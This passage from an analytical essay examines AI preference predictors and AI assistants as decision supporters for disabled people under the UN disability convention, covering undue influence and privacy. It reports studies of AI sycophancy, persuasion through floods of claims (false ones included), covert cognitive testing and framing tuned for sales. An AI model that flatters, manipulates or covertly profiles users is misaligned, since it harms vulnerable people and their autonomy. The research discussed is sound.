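The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. They imagine a patient with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused intravenous medication even while able to decide. They think surrogates should not refuse the medication for that reason, because the fear does not reflect what the patient most cares about. This is close to Szmukler's distinction, with the fear of needles as a preference and the patient's wish to recover as part of the will.

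If predictors should aim at a person's deeper values, the existing evidence doesn't show how well they do it, because the studies of surrogates and the Swiss models all measured agreement with what people said they would choose. These tests would count a model as correct for predicting a needle-phobic patient's refusal, even though that would be the wrong advice, and might mark down a model that advised treatment. Researchers would need some independent way to establish a person's deeper values, perhaps by interviewing people at length, explaining the medical facts, and asking again some weeks later. Until they have one, nobody can tell whether a model's predictions reflect a patient's deeper values or just the choice its designers consider sensible. Relatives deciding for an unconscious patient face the same uncertainty, but it would be far more dangerous to use such a model to overrule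 someone who was awake and refusing.

### Patients who leave a model little to learn from

Predictors are best suited to patients like S, who was an ordinary adult with a phone and an email account until she collapsed. Daniel has never written anything, and a population model is a poor guide to him because it is built from the responses of people who can answer survey questions. Earp and colleagues accept a critic's point that people also express preferences through gestures and facial expressions, and note that current models can learn from video and sound. A system might detect that Daniel hums before he is content and goes quiet before he is distressed, which could help a new carer. But people like his mother would first have to label the recordings. The model would then learn her interpretation of Daniel, including her mistakes, and its output might look like independent confirmation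 of that interpretation.

*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors to improve decisions about best interests as well. This avoids asking what Daniel would decide if he had abilities he has never had. It would not satisfy the Committee, although information about what Daniel enjoys would be equally useful to someone interpreting his will.

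Leila has the opposite problem, because there is too much material and it conflicts. She may write fifty messages a day during her manic weeks and hardly any in a quiet month. Unless someone told the engineers which messages to leave out, the model would learn most from the periods she wants it to ignore. But choosing those messages would already mean deciding which of her conflicting wishes to believe. Leila is also awake and talking, and *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* states that an inferred preference must not replace a patient's current account when the patient can take part in the decision. Her sister may have good grounds for following the directive over Leila's protests, but those grounds come from what Leila wrote and signed when she was well, and a prediction would add nothing to them.

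## What an AI supporter would have to do

A preference predictor would be for someone like S, who can no longer say what she wants. Ruth, who has to decide about the shared flat, can say what she wants. An AI system on her phone could take over some of her supporters' work, such as explaining the tenancy agreement or working out whether she can afford the rent. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities was thinking mainly of human supporters, but paragraph 17 of its General Comment does not rule out software. It leaves the form of support open, and counts clear information from a bank and new methods of communication as support.

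Researchers know little about how well such software would support decision-making. The United Nations' *Leaving no one behind* (2025), a background note on AI for a conference of the Convention's member states, describes a lack of statistics and few evidence-based studies. Disabled people's opinions of AI products range from positive to "very disappointing". The note cites research on a tool that tells blind people who is nearby, and on a wheelchair that people steer with facial expressions. It has only one sentence on tools for people with cognitive disabilities, which is about personalised help with daily tasks and gives no reference.

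### What current systems can contribute

The simplest thing an AI supporter could do is rewrite documents. A language model can turn Ruth's twelve-page agreement into two pages of short sentences within a minute, and can explain the word "deposit" to her as often as she asks. But if the short version omits a clause that makes Ruth liable for her friend's share of the rent, she may misunderstand the lease even though she understands every sentence. Researchers could test for this by giving people with intellectual disabilities either an AI version or one prepared by a person, then asking them what the contract would require them to do. The UN note mentions no such trial. In *Transforming Perceptions*, Hadar Souval, Haber and colleagues propose generative AI as a "cognitive copilot" for daily tasks and conversations, but the paper is a literature review with no participants of its own.

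London, Razin and colleagues, in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, consider assistants that would record the gist of a doctor's visit for someone with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking or memory that falls short of dementia. Summarising speech is harder than shortening a document because, as they point out, people often mean something other than what they literally say. Suppose a landlord tells Ruth "I suppose a cat would be all right" in a tone that means he would much rather she didn't get one. A summary that reads "cats allowed" would leave out his reluctance and could start a quarrel.

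Communication aids work best for people whose difficulty is physical. *Rights of persons with disabilities* (Quinn, 2021), a report by the UN's Special Rapporteur on disability rights, lists eye-tracking, voice recognition and speech-to-text software. Someone who uses these tools usually knows what she wants to say and can correct the machine's mistakes. A person in the last stages of dementia may be unable to do either. Tools that would turn a person's sounds or gestures into symbols or actions are still largely prototypes, according to *Assistive Intelligence* (Mohapatra and Ghaiumy Anaraky, 2026), a review of AI across the stages of dementia. The review also cites software that detects pain in images of faces with a sensitivity and specificity of about 98 per cent, meaning that it misses few painful faces and raises few false alarms. Daniel's mother might learn from such software that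 his hip hurts this morning, but she could not learn what he wants done about it.

For planning and reminders, Mohapatra and Ghaiumy Anaraky describe pill dispensers that prompt someone at the right time, prompt again if they miss the dose, and then alert a relative. Most AI tools for dementia still don't adapt their reminders as the person's abilities or preferences change. In one pilot, older adults used an app with a virtual assistant that prompted them to reminisce. They called it "helpful, easy to use, and enjoyable", and their mood improved, but the pilot was not about decisions. Some planning tools barely count as support. The review presents a GPS system that guides people with dementia back into a "safe zone" as a way to preserve their freedom of movement, but the system restricts the freedom of a woman whose friend lives outside the zone.

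Chatbots seem best suited to talking through options. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *HearsayBench*, though without observing anyone make a decision. They wrote 400 messages of the kind people might send when the law, poverty, distance, illness or disability limits what they can do. The messages never state the limit, because people rarely explain what they live with every day. One concerns a doctoral student in the United States who cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency visa is no use to her. The researchers gave the messages to 15 models, one of which, Gemini-3.5-Flash, scored every answer from 1 to 5, including its own. On a sample, its scores agreed closely with those of human markers.

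All 15 models in the benchmark scored higher for recognising the person's situation than for giving advice the person could act on, with an average drop of 24 per cent. The gap was small for the strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, which scored 4.41 and 4.17. No model averaged more than 3.08 for advice that was safe to follow. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 4.76 for its tone but only 2.68 on social harm, such as punishment by a family or employer. For example, Ruth might ask whether sharing a flat is a good idea without mentioning that the manager of her group home controls her spending money and dislikes the plan. Advice to announce her decision tonight could make her next few weeks miserable, however kindly it was worded. Disability was only one of several constraints in the benchmark, so the averages are a rough guide to how models would advise disabled people.

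### People with the greatest needs

Paragraph 29 of the General Comment lists what every system of supported decision-making must include, starting with support that is available to everyone, however much they need. But current assistants are most useful to people who need little help. London and colleagues observe that to set a useful reminder, a user has to notice that an event matters, choose the right moment for the alert and work out the steps in between. Someone with mild cognitive impairment is losing these abilities. A relative can set up the device, but some people have no relative to ask and others would find the help intrusive.

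Designers could make the assistant raise matters without being asked, but it would then also be selecting which matters reach the person. If it reminded Ruth about her dentist but never about her friend's offer, that omission would influence her decision. She could check the assistant's work, but London and colleagues note that a lot of checking would cancel the benefit, and that the people who most need help may be the least able to check.

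Software has an advantage for people who have nobody to support them, because it is available at any hour and doesn't depend on having family nearby. But many isolated people are also offline. The UN note reports that across 46 countries or areas, internet use was on average 11 percentage points lower among disabled people than among others. *Rights of persons with disabilities and digital technologies and devices* (2025), from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), reports that 41 per cent of disabled women in Uganda owned a mobile phone, compared with 71 per cent of disabled men.

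The Committee also says that unusual communication must not prevent someone from getting support, even if very few people understand it. AI is furthest from meeting this requirement. Engineers build speech recognition from recordings of many speakers, but perhaps four people understand Daniel. Quinn thinks developers can build data sets that represent the full variety of disability, though he calls this challenging because disability is so fluid and diverse. A larger data set would hardly help Daniel, since the only relevant examples are his own, and his mother would have to explain them first.

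### Whose wishes the answers serve

Support, however intensive, must follow the person's will and preferences, not what others think is in their best interests. A chatbot that Ruth has just installed has no information about her, so its response when she makes a risky choice depends heavily on its developer's instructions.

The two best-known sets of instructions start close to the Committee's position. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, the assistant should point this out and then respect the user's wishes, unless another rule prevents it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells its Claude models to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. When somebody wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should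 generally lean towards their autonomy.

Anthropic also asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing, and to be more careful where vulnerable people may be using it. The Committee would have reason to worry about both. A view about what will help Ruth flourish can easily become a view about her best interests. And if the system became more guarded when she mentioned her disability, she would get less help than another tenant with the same question, which looks a lot like the status approach. A defender could answer that good friends think about Ruth's long-term happiness too. The difference between a friend and a guardian shows when she rejects the advice, and at that point both companies' rules mostly favour the user, though it would take tests to show whether the models follow them.

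A model with a false picture of disabled people can also work against Ruth's wishes without overruling her. Hadar Souval and colleagues describe a study in which Gadiraju and co-workers held 19 focus groups with 56 disabled people, who tried a chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot often focused too much on wheelchairs and neglected other disabilities. It portrayed disabled people as passive, sad and lonely, or as inspiration for everyone else. A supporter with that picture of Ruth might describe the dangers of the flat at length and its pleasures only briefly. The chatbot is several generations old, so current systems may not have the same faults.

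*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps in what models know. It asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more welcoming to disabled people, and counted how many of nine kinds of disability each answer covered. The models' average coverage ranged from 44 to 64 per cent. Most answers dealt with sight, hearing and mobility. Few models mentioned speech impairments in more than 30 per cent of their answers, and answers also often left out genetic and developmental conditions such as Down's syndrome.

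The exact scores are not very reliable. The researchers capped answers at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which leaves little room to cover nine kinds of disability. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, was a judge of the answers and got the highest score. Newer models have since replaced those in the study. But the length limit does not explain why the answers kept leaving out the same groups, whose members are often the ones who need support with decisions.

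### Recognition and challenge

Under paragraph 29, people must be able to obtain legal recognition for the supporters they formally choose. Third parties must be able to check a supporter's identity and challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring the person's wishes. It is hard to see how a program could hold such a position, because a court can't impose the same penalties on software that it can on a human supporter who betrays Ruth, such as removal from the role, compensation or prison.

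Somebody else would have to owe Ruth the duties. London and colleagues argue that an assistant with access to the most private parts of a person's life should act as a fiduciary, loyal to the user's interests alone. The law could place that duty on the company that sells the assistant, or on a human supporter whom Ruth appoints and who uses the program with her. Appointing a person fits existing support laws better, and it gives the landlord somebody to ring when he doubts a message.

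An AI supporter might in one respect be easier to challenge than a human one. Ruth's talks with her sister leave no record, but an assistant can keep a transcript, and with Ruth's permission an outsider who suspected pressure could read what it told her. Finding out why it gave that advice would be much harder. Quinn explains that companies conceal how their systems work to protect intellectual property, and that no one could follow the reasoning of the more complex systems.

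Existing rights to challenge automated decisions may not apply to advice from an AI supporter. OHCHR cites a Kenyan data protection law that lets people challenge decisions based solely on automated processing. An assistant that only advises Ruth makes no decision, so such a law would probably not cover it, however strongly the advice shaped her choice. OHCHR also recommends independent bodies to oversee governments' digital services, including their use of AI. A similar body could test AI supporters with typical dilemmas before anyone relied on them, which isn't possible with a human supporter such as a cousin.

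### Cost

States must ensure that support costs the person little or nothing. AI looks attractive here because one more conversation costs a company much less than an hour of a trained facilitator's time, and many chatbots have free versions. But the phone, the internet connection and any specialised equipment still cost money. The UN note says that many useful AI tools are unavailable or too expensive, even in some developed countries, and recommends subsidies for disabled people who cannot afford the essential ones. OHCHR reports that only 38 per cent of African states subsidise assistive products or cover them through public finance or insurance.

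A low price may not be enough either. OHCHR cites research from Bangladesh and Kenya in which only about 10 per cent of disabled people used smartphone accessibility features, partly because few knew about them. Speech tools also work in only some languages.

A free assistant can have a conflict of interest. If advertisers pay for Ruth's assistant, the company earns more when she chooses a flat, a loan or a phone contract from one of them. Article 12(4) requires support to be free of conflicts of interest, and a human supporter who took commission from landlords would plainly breach it. London and colleagues similarly say that a duty of loyalty has important implications for how companies pay for these assistants. A state that wanted a free supporter without this conflict would probably have to fund one itself.

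### Saying no to an AI supporter

A person must be able to refuse support, and to change or end the arrangement at any time. Ending it is easier when the supporter is an app than when it is the person's mother. Ruby, in the Australian interviews, feared losing her helpers if she ignored their advice. A chatbot will keep answering her questions even if she ignores its advice, which could give someone in her position more freedom.

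Switching assistants may be harder. After two years, Ruth's assistant would hold notes on how she likes things explained, which people she trusts and what went wrong last time. Unless she can take the notes with her, she would have to start again. The company can also replace the model behind the app overnight, giving her a new supporter under the same name without asking her to approve it.

The right to refuse also depends on having an alternative. If a care company replaced Ruth's key worker with an app, she could switch it off, but she would have no key worker to turn to. Quinn warns that service providers could use AI to reduce or eliminate human carers, putting disabled people's mental health at serious risk and leaving them more segregated and isolated. OHCHR says that digital technology should complement human interaction and never replace it, and that human support remains crucial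 in complex surroundings and emergencies, especially for people with intellectual, visual or hearing impairments.

### Support without a capacity test

The Committee holds that access to support must not depend on an assessment of mental capacity, and asks for new, non-discriminatory ways to measure how much support people need. Commercial chatbots meet the first requirement because anyone can open one. It is harder to meet when a state pays for support, because officials then have to decide who gets how much, and they may use language models to help them decide.

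*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 doctors and 17 psychologists on invented case files about people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. The main question came from Poland's disability boards, which ask whether someone needs constant or long-term help because of a greatly limited ability to live independently. The average number of cases given a yes was 5.35 for psychologists, 3.67 for doctors and 3.57 for the models.

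The groups defined "basic life need" differently. Most psychologists included communication and relationships, while most doctors named getting out of bed, eating and dressing. Most of the models answered much as the doctors did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed communication as a need but did not approve more people as a result. Among both humans and models, the yes-or-no answers were not significantly related to their own ratings of how well each person functioned. The models also scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about willingness to admit mistakes, but this did not make their judgements more consistent.

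The samples were small. Each expert read ten cases and each model read twenty, and the researchers do not explain whether the averages account for this. If they do not, the models approved support about half as often as the experts did. Either way, a model that limited support like this could turn down an autistic woman who can dress and feed herself but cannot make a landlord understand her.

An assistant could also covertly test its user's mental capacity. Mohapatra and Ghaiumy Anaraky suggest that people with early dementia might use a journaling chatbot that "subtly assesses their memory and thinking during conversation". They cite a study that used recorded speech to predict, with about 78 per cent accuracy, whether mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's disease. Early warning could be valuable to someone who had asked for it. But a woman who opens the app to remember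 her appointments would be tested without knowing it, and in a country with guardianship, a judge could see the results. Quinn says that profiling disabled people without their knowledge threatens their autonomy, and that consent must be informed and never assumed.

### Building skills or replacing them

In paragraph 24, the Committee says that support should build people's confidence and skills so that they can manage with less of it later, if they wish. States must also train people to judge when they need less.

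An assistant could be designed to simply tell Ruth that she can afford the rent. Or it could be designed to set out her wages, the rent and the food bill, do the subtraction with her the first time, and leave the last step to her the next time. Few human supporters have the time to do this at every opportunity. But most people want a quick answer from a chatbot, and a company that charges by the month has little reason to teach its users to manage without it.

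London and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who delegate tasks to technology can lose attention, engagement and skill. They also warn that users may adjust their goals to suit what the system does well. If the assistant books cinema tickets well but arranges visits badly, the user may gradually see more films and fewer friends without deciding to.

The words "if they wish" matter, because not everyone wants lessons. Most people never learn to do their own conveyancing, and Ruth may not want to spend her evenings on arithmetic. A sensible test, used in Anthropic's constitution, is whether the person would endorse relying on the system if they thought about it. The aim has to be different for people with dementia, because their need for support will grow whatever anyone teaches them. An assistant that helped a man with dementia keep choosing his own clothes and visitors for an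 extra year would have done well, even if he depended on it more each month.

To measure the effect on skills, researchers could ask people with intellectual disabilities to work through a practice decision alone, give half of them an AI assistant and the other half ordinary human help for six months, and then have everyone work through a similar decision alone. If the assistant's users did worse than before, the assistant would have replaced their skills, even if they were satisfied with it.

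### Community and privacy

Under paragraph 45, states should base support in the community and recognise the help that friends, family and schools already give. AI might weaken or strengthen those ties. Mohapatra and Ghaiumy Anaraky cite a review in which six of nine studies found that older people felt less lonely after using a social robot or an AI companion. Feeling less lonely is valuable, but it is different from having a neighbour who notices that you have lost weight or a friend who will lend you a van on moving day. Ruth's assistant would strengthen her community ties more by helping her write to her friend than by keeping her company all evening.

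The UN's papers agree that human contact is needed but contain little about AI as a supporter. Quinn gives Article 12 one paragraph, mostly on consent and profiling. He writes mainly about discrimination by systems that others use on disabled people, such as recruitment software that misreads an autistic candidate's face. He concludes that AI can be a force for good, that governments and companies must admit and correct the harm it has done, and that the debate needs a "fundamental reset" based on the Convention. The 2025 background note covers access, bias and cost but not Article 12, although its subject is disabled people's participation in society.

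Disability organisations have worked on similar problems. According to the UN note, the European Disability Forum, a network of such organisations, responded to the European Union's AI Act with a guide that helps its members monitor how their countries apply it. In a 2021 survey by the Forum, 45 per cent of disabled people in the EU reported difficulty using digital public services. OHCHR reports that Inclusion International, which represents people with intellectual disabilities and their families, helped develop an app for self-advocates in Kenya. The app is for people who want to speak for themselves, which makes it closer to the support described in Article 12 than most of the products in the UN's papers.

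The last requirement is privacy. In paragraph 47, the Committee objects that substitute decision-makers usually gain access to a lot of personal information, and it insists that supporters respect the person's privacy. An AI supporter could easily learn more than any guardian. London and colleagues point out that a helpful assistant needs a detailed record of someone's goals, preferences and abilities, and that it would create new sensitive information, such as an estimate of how fast the person's mind is declining. It would also record information about other people, such as the debts of Ruth's friend, who never agreed to have them discussed with a machine.

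Good design could reduce the exposure. An assistant could store its notes on Ruth's own phone and ask her before telling anyone anything, unlike the pill dispenser that reports a missed dose to the family. Quinn says that disabled people's data includes what algorithms infer about them as well as what they write, and that they should have support to understand, share, control and delete it. Ruth may therefore need help from someone other than the assistant to check what it has concluded about her.

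## When help becomes control

An assistant that knows what worries Ruth and whom she trusts could explain the shared flat in the way she will best understand. It could also use that knowledge to talk her into or out of the flat. Article 12(4) forbids undue influence. In paragraph 22 of General Comment No. 1, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities identifies such influence by "signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation" in how the supporter and the person interact.

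Someone applying this definition would look at how Ruth and her brother behave together, not at whether the flat is a good idea. If Ruth falls silent whenever he comes in, that may be a sign of fear. If he falsely tells her that tenants can't have visitors, that may be deception.

### The older doctrine in contract law

English courts were setting aside gifts and contracts for undue influence long before the Convention existed. A person can prove that someone improperly pressured them, but it can often be enough to show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives would hardly account for it. The other party must then show that the person acted freely, perhaps by proving that the person had independent advice. If the claim succeeds, the person can cancel the transaction.

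In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood whose rules discouraged outside advice, and had given its head most of her property. The judges found no deception or improper pressure beyond what followed from her vows and the rules. They still thought she could have recovered what remained of the gifts if she had not waited years after leaving to sue. The case seems to show none of the Committee's five signs.

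With their approach, the courts can therefore detect influence that an observer would miss. But the approach also puts disabled people at a disadvantage, because deciding whether a transaction needs explaining means looking at its merits, as the outcome approach does. A judge who expects people like Ruth to live in group homes may think her tenancy needs explaining and her neighbour's does not. The remedy limits the harm, since Ruth normally decides whether to cancel the tenancy.

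Undue influence is also different from a failure to understand. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a case about wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' debts, Lord Nicholls observed that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's influence. Someone under such influence could therefore pass the functional test easily.

### Information, advice, persuasion and nudges

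Almost everything a supporter says has some influence, and most of it is legitimate. Ruth's supporter might say any of these things about the flat:

- **Information:** "Your half of the rent is £450 a month, and you take home £1,100."
- **Advice:** "I'd spend a weekend there before signing anything."
- **Rational persuasion:** "You hate the bus, and you could walk to work from there, so I think you should take it."
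- **A nudge:** "I've put the flat at the top of your list, and I'll ring the landlord on Monday unless you tell me not to."
- **Undue influence:** "If you move out, don't expect me to come when something goes wrong."

When Ruth is given information, she draws the conclusion herself. Advice gives her a conclusion, and rational persuasion adds reasons that she can check and reject. She may find, for instance, that she doesn't mind the bus that much.

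Nudges are closer to the border between help and control. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word in 2008, used it for a way of arranging options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. Ruth's supporter has made the phone call happen by default, so if she forgets about it, the call goes ahead, which favours the flat. She can still tell him to stop it, if she knows about it and finds it easy to contradict him. The threat, by contrast, makes her afraid of what he will do if she chooses the flat, without giving her any reason to think it unsuitable.

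### Reliance and the right to make mistakes

The Committee writes that everyone risks undue influence, but that relying on others for support may increase the risk. Ruth can't easily check a summary of a lease she can't read. Her supporter could also stop helping her, as Ruby feared her helpers would. Isolation makes both problems worse, and Kohn notes that having several supporters reduces the risk of exploitation.

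An AI supporter could make a user more isolated by being pleasant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which followed a representative American sample for three weeks. People who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI came to find human company more of an effort. This is a greater risk for someone who has few friends.

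Protection can become control, so it has to let people take the risks and make the mistakes that paragraph 22 allows. Suppose Ruth's friend has talked her into sharing the flat by being enthusiastic about it for a month. A social worker who blocked the move to protect Ruth from her friend would be overruling Ruth. The social worker could instead see her alone, find her somebody else to talk to, or ask the landlord for another week. If Ruth still wants the flat and the arrangement collapses by Christmas, that isn't evidence that anyone controlled her, since many people share flats with enthusiastic friends and regret it.

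### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade others competitively or professionally. They recruited 6,923 adults online for four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or a machine.

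The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

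The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of its claims were false.

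Much of this was ordinary persuasion by the Committee's definition, because the AI gave reasons and threatened nobody. But giving Ruth reasons respects her judgement only if she has time to consider them, and she needs short sentences. Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour might persuade her just because she couldn't answer them all. The Committee's list includes deception, but a listener who doesn't notice that a claim is false shows no sign of being deceived.

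The experiments do not show that an ordinary assistant would do this to her. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, the topics were mostly political, and the human persuaders were strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the result may not hold for human persuaders whom the listener knows and trusts. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring when the decision is a lease, because Ruth needs to stay persuaded only until she signs.

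### Flattery

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with and praise users more than is warranted "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them on average.

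The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Half talked to a flattering model and half to one that did not flatter them. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more. In a related experiment with written scenarios, telling people whether a reply came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to these judgements.

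Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more reassuring result by including people who used no AI. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either had no chat or chatted with an ordinary AI or a more flattering one, and made their choice. The ordinary AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made them slightly more accurate where there was a right answer. Extra flattery weakened this benefit but did not reverse it. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the AI would push people further the way they were already leaning.

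The two experiments probably had different results because the AI had different information to offer. In an investment task, it can supply facts that the participant lacks, and Conlon and Schwardmann think that this information outweighs the flattery. In a quarrel, it is given only one side's account and has little other information to weigh against it. A flattering assistant might therefore help Ruth work out whether she can afford the rent, but help her poorly when she asks whether her sister is being unfair.

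Users don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Participants found the extra-flattering AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But users also dislike getting no flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a user study of assistants with different personas, an "objective" assistant received an average trust rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. A company that made its assistant blunter for Ruth's sake might lose customers.

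Flattery is hard to recognise as undue influence because it never contradicts the person, and so looks like respect for their will. If Ruth tends to agree with whoever spoke to her most recently, a supporter who praises whatever she said last turns that other person's opinion into her decision. For Leila, the woman with bipolar disorder who wrote a directive against her own manic spending, an assistant that praised her generosity at four in the morning could do more harm than one that argued with her.

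### Users who hand over their judgement

Influence sometimes begins with the person being influenced. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

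Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent in those about health.

Some users asked "what should I say" dozens of times and sent the AI's messages to partners or relatives word for word. A few came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In most of the worrying cases, the user had asked for the verdict or the script and seldom resisted it. User approval was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm, but much lower where users showed signs of having acted against their own values.

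Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it leads people away from what they believe and value. By that test, the 87-year-old Australian woman who was glad to hand her affairs to her daughter need not have been harmed. A single conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm. The model's ratings are also rough. They came within one level of the human rating in over 95 per cent of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a severe case rated as moderate would still count as within one level. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

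None of these studies was designed to measure effects on people with cognitive disabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. Conlon and Schwardmann required participants to answer two comprehension questions correctly before each task, which would have excluded some of the people Article 12 is about. Cheng and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States. Sharma and colleagues rated vulnerability, by which they meant distress, crisis and isolation, and found that harm was more likely where vulnerability was greater. Some participants in each sample may well have had a cognitive disability that the researchers didn't know about. One ground for concern is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among the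 better informed (5.4 points).

### Steering without any of the signs

A supporter can steer Ruth through the order in which options appear, how often each comes up, and how each is worded. An assistant might describe five other places first and reach the flat only when she is tired. It might mention the damp bathroom in four conversations and the short walk to work in one. It could do all this in a kind tone and without saying anything false.

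Wording can do the same with a single number. Suppose a doctor offers Ruth a tablet that prevents migraines. In a year, 2 in 1,000 women who don't take it get a blood clot, and so do 3 in 1,000 who do (the figures are invented). An assistant could truthfully tell her either of these things:

- "The tablet raises your risk of a clot by 50 per cent."
- "With the tablet, 99.7 per cent of women don't get a clot."

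The 50 per cent is the one extra clot divided by the two that would have happened anyway. The 99.7 per cent is the 997 women in 1,000 who don't get a clot, and it sounds safe partly because the matching figure without the tablet, 99.8 per cent, is missing. Ruth needs to know that for every 1,000 women who take the tablet for a year, one more will get a clot. Such wording affects experts too. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that patients, students and doctors were all less inclined to choose surgery for lung cancer when they read the odds of dying instead of the odds of surviving.

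Paragraph 22 lists "manipulation", which could cover all this, but the Committee does not define the word. If it means any presentation that affects the choice, every supporter manipulates, because something has to come first. If it means deliberate trickery, it does not cover a program that misleads without anyone intending it to. A more workable definition would depend on why the supporter uses a particular presentation. A supporter who mentions the damp first because Ruth has asthma is helping her decide, but one who does so because people who hear about damp stay in their group homes is manipulating her, even if the damp is real.

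For an AI system, the conversation will seldom contain the evidence about this. An observer looking for fear or aggression in Ruth's chat history would find only a polite and patient assistant. But a company may have tested several versions of the explanation on thousands of users, and its records would show whether it kept the version that people understood best or the one that made most of them say yes.

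### A supporter whose owner sells the product

Suppose the company that owns Ruth's assistant also makes the tablet, and that 50 of every 100 women accept it when they hear the plain version of the risk, but 60 accept when they hear only the 99.7 per cent. The second wording gains the company ten customers per hundred. If engineers automatically keep whichever wording leads to more sales, the assistant will end up using it, even if no manager orders this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots persuaded people to make purchases, so the commercial motive is realistic.

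Article 12(4) forbids such a conflict of interest, so disclosing it with a notice reading "we make this tablet" is not enough. The notice might not help Ruth much either, because she needs the assistant to explain things to her and would have to work out for herself how the company's interest had affected the explanation.

A complete ban on conflicts of interest would be hard to apply to families. Ruth's mother may receive a carer's allowance that stops if Ruth moves out, but she may also be the person who understands Ruth best. A relative's conflict usually affects only a few decisions, though, and others can often see it. A reasonable rule for both relatives and AI assistants would be to step aside from decisions in which they or their owners have a financial stake. Ruth's mother could still help with everything except the move. The assistant could explain migraines but would have to refer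 Ruth elsewhere for advice on whether to take its owner's migraine tablet.

The Committee also asks health staff to ensure, as far as they can, that supporters do not unduly influence patients' decisions. A doctor may notice that a husband answers every question for his wife, but has no way of noticing what an app told Ruth the evening before.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans companies from selling or using two kinds of AI system. The first uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The second exploits vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour. Both bans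 apply even if distorting behaviour was not the system's objective, but only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploiting disability fills part of the gap in paragraph 22. If Ruth's assistant had learned that she agrees to anything she hears three times, and had made each offer three times, the ban could apply even if the assistant never threatened or lied to her. The Committee should have no objection to the ban, because it restricts companies without taking legal agency away from disabled people.

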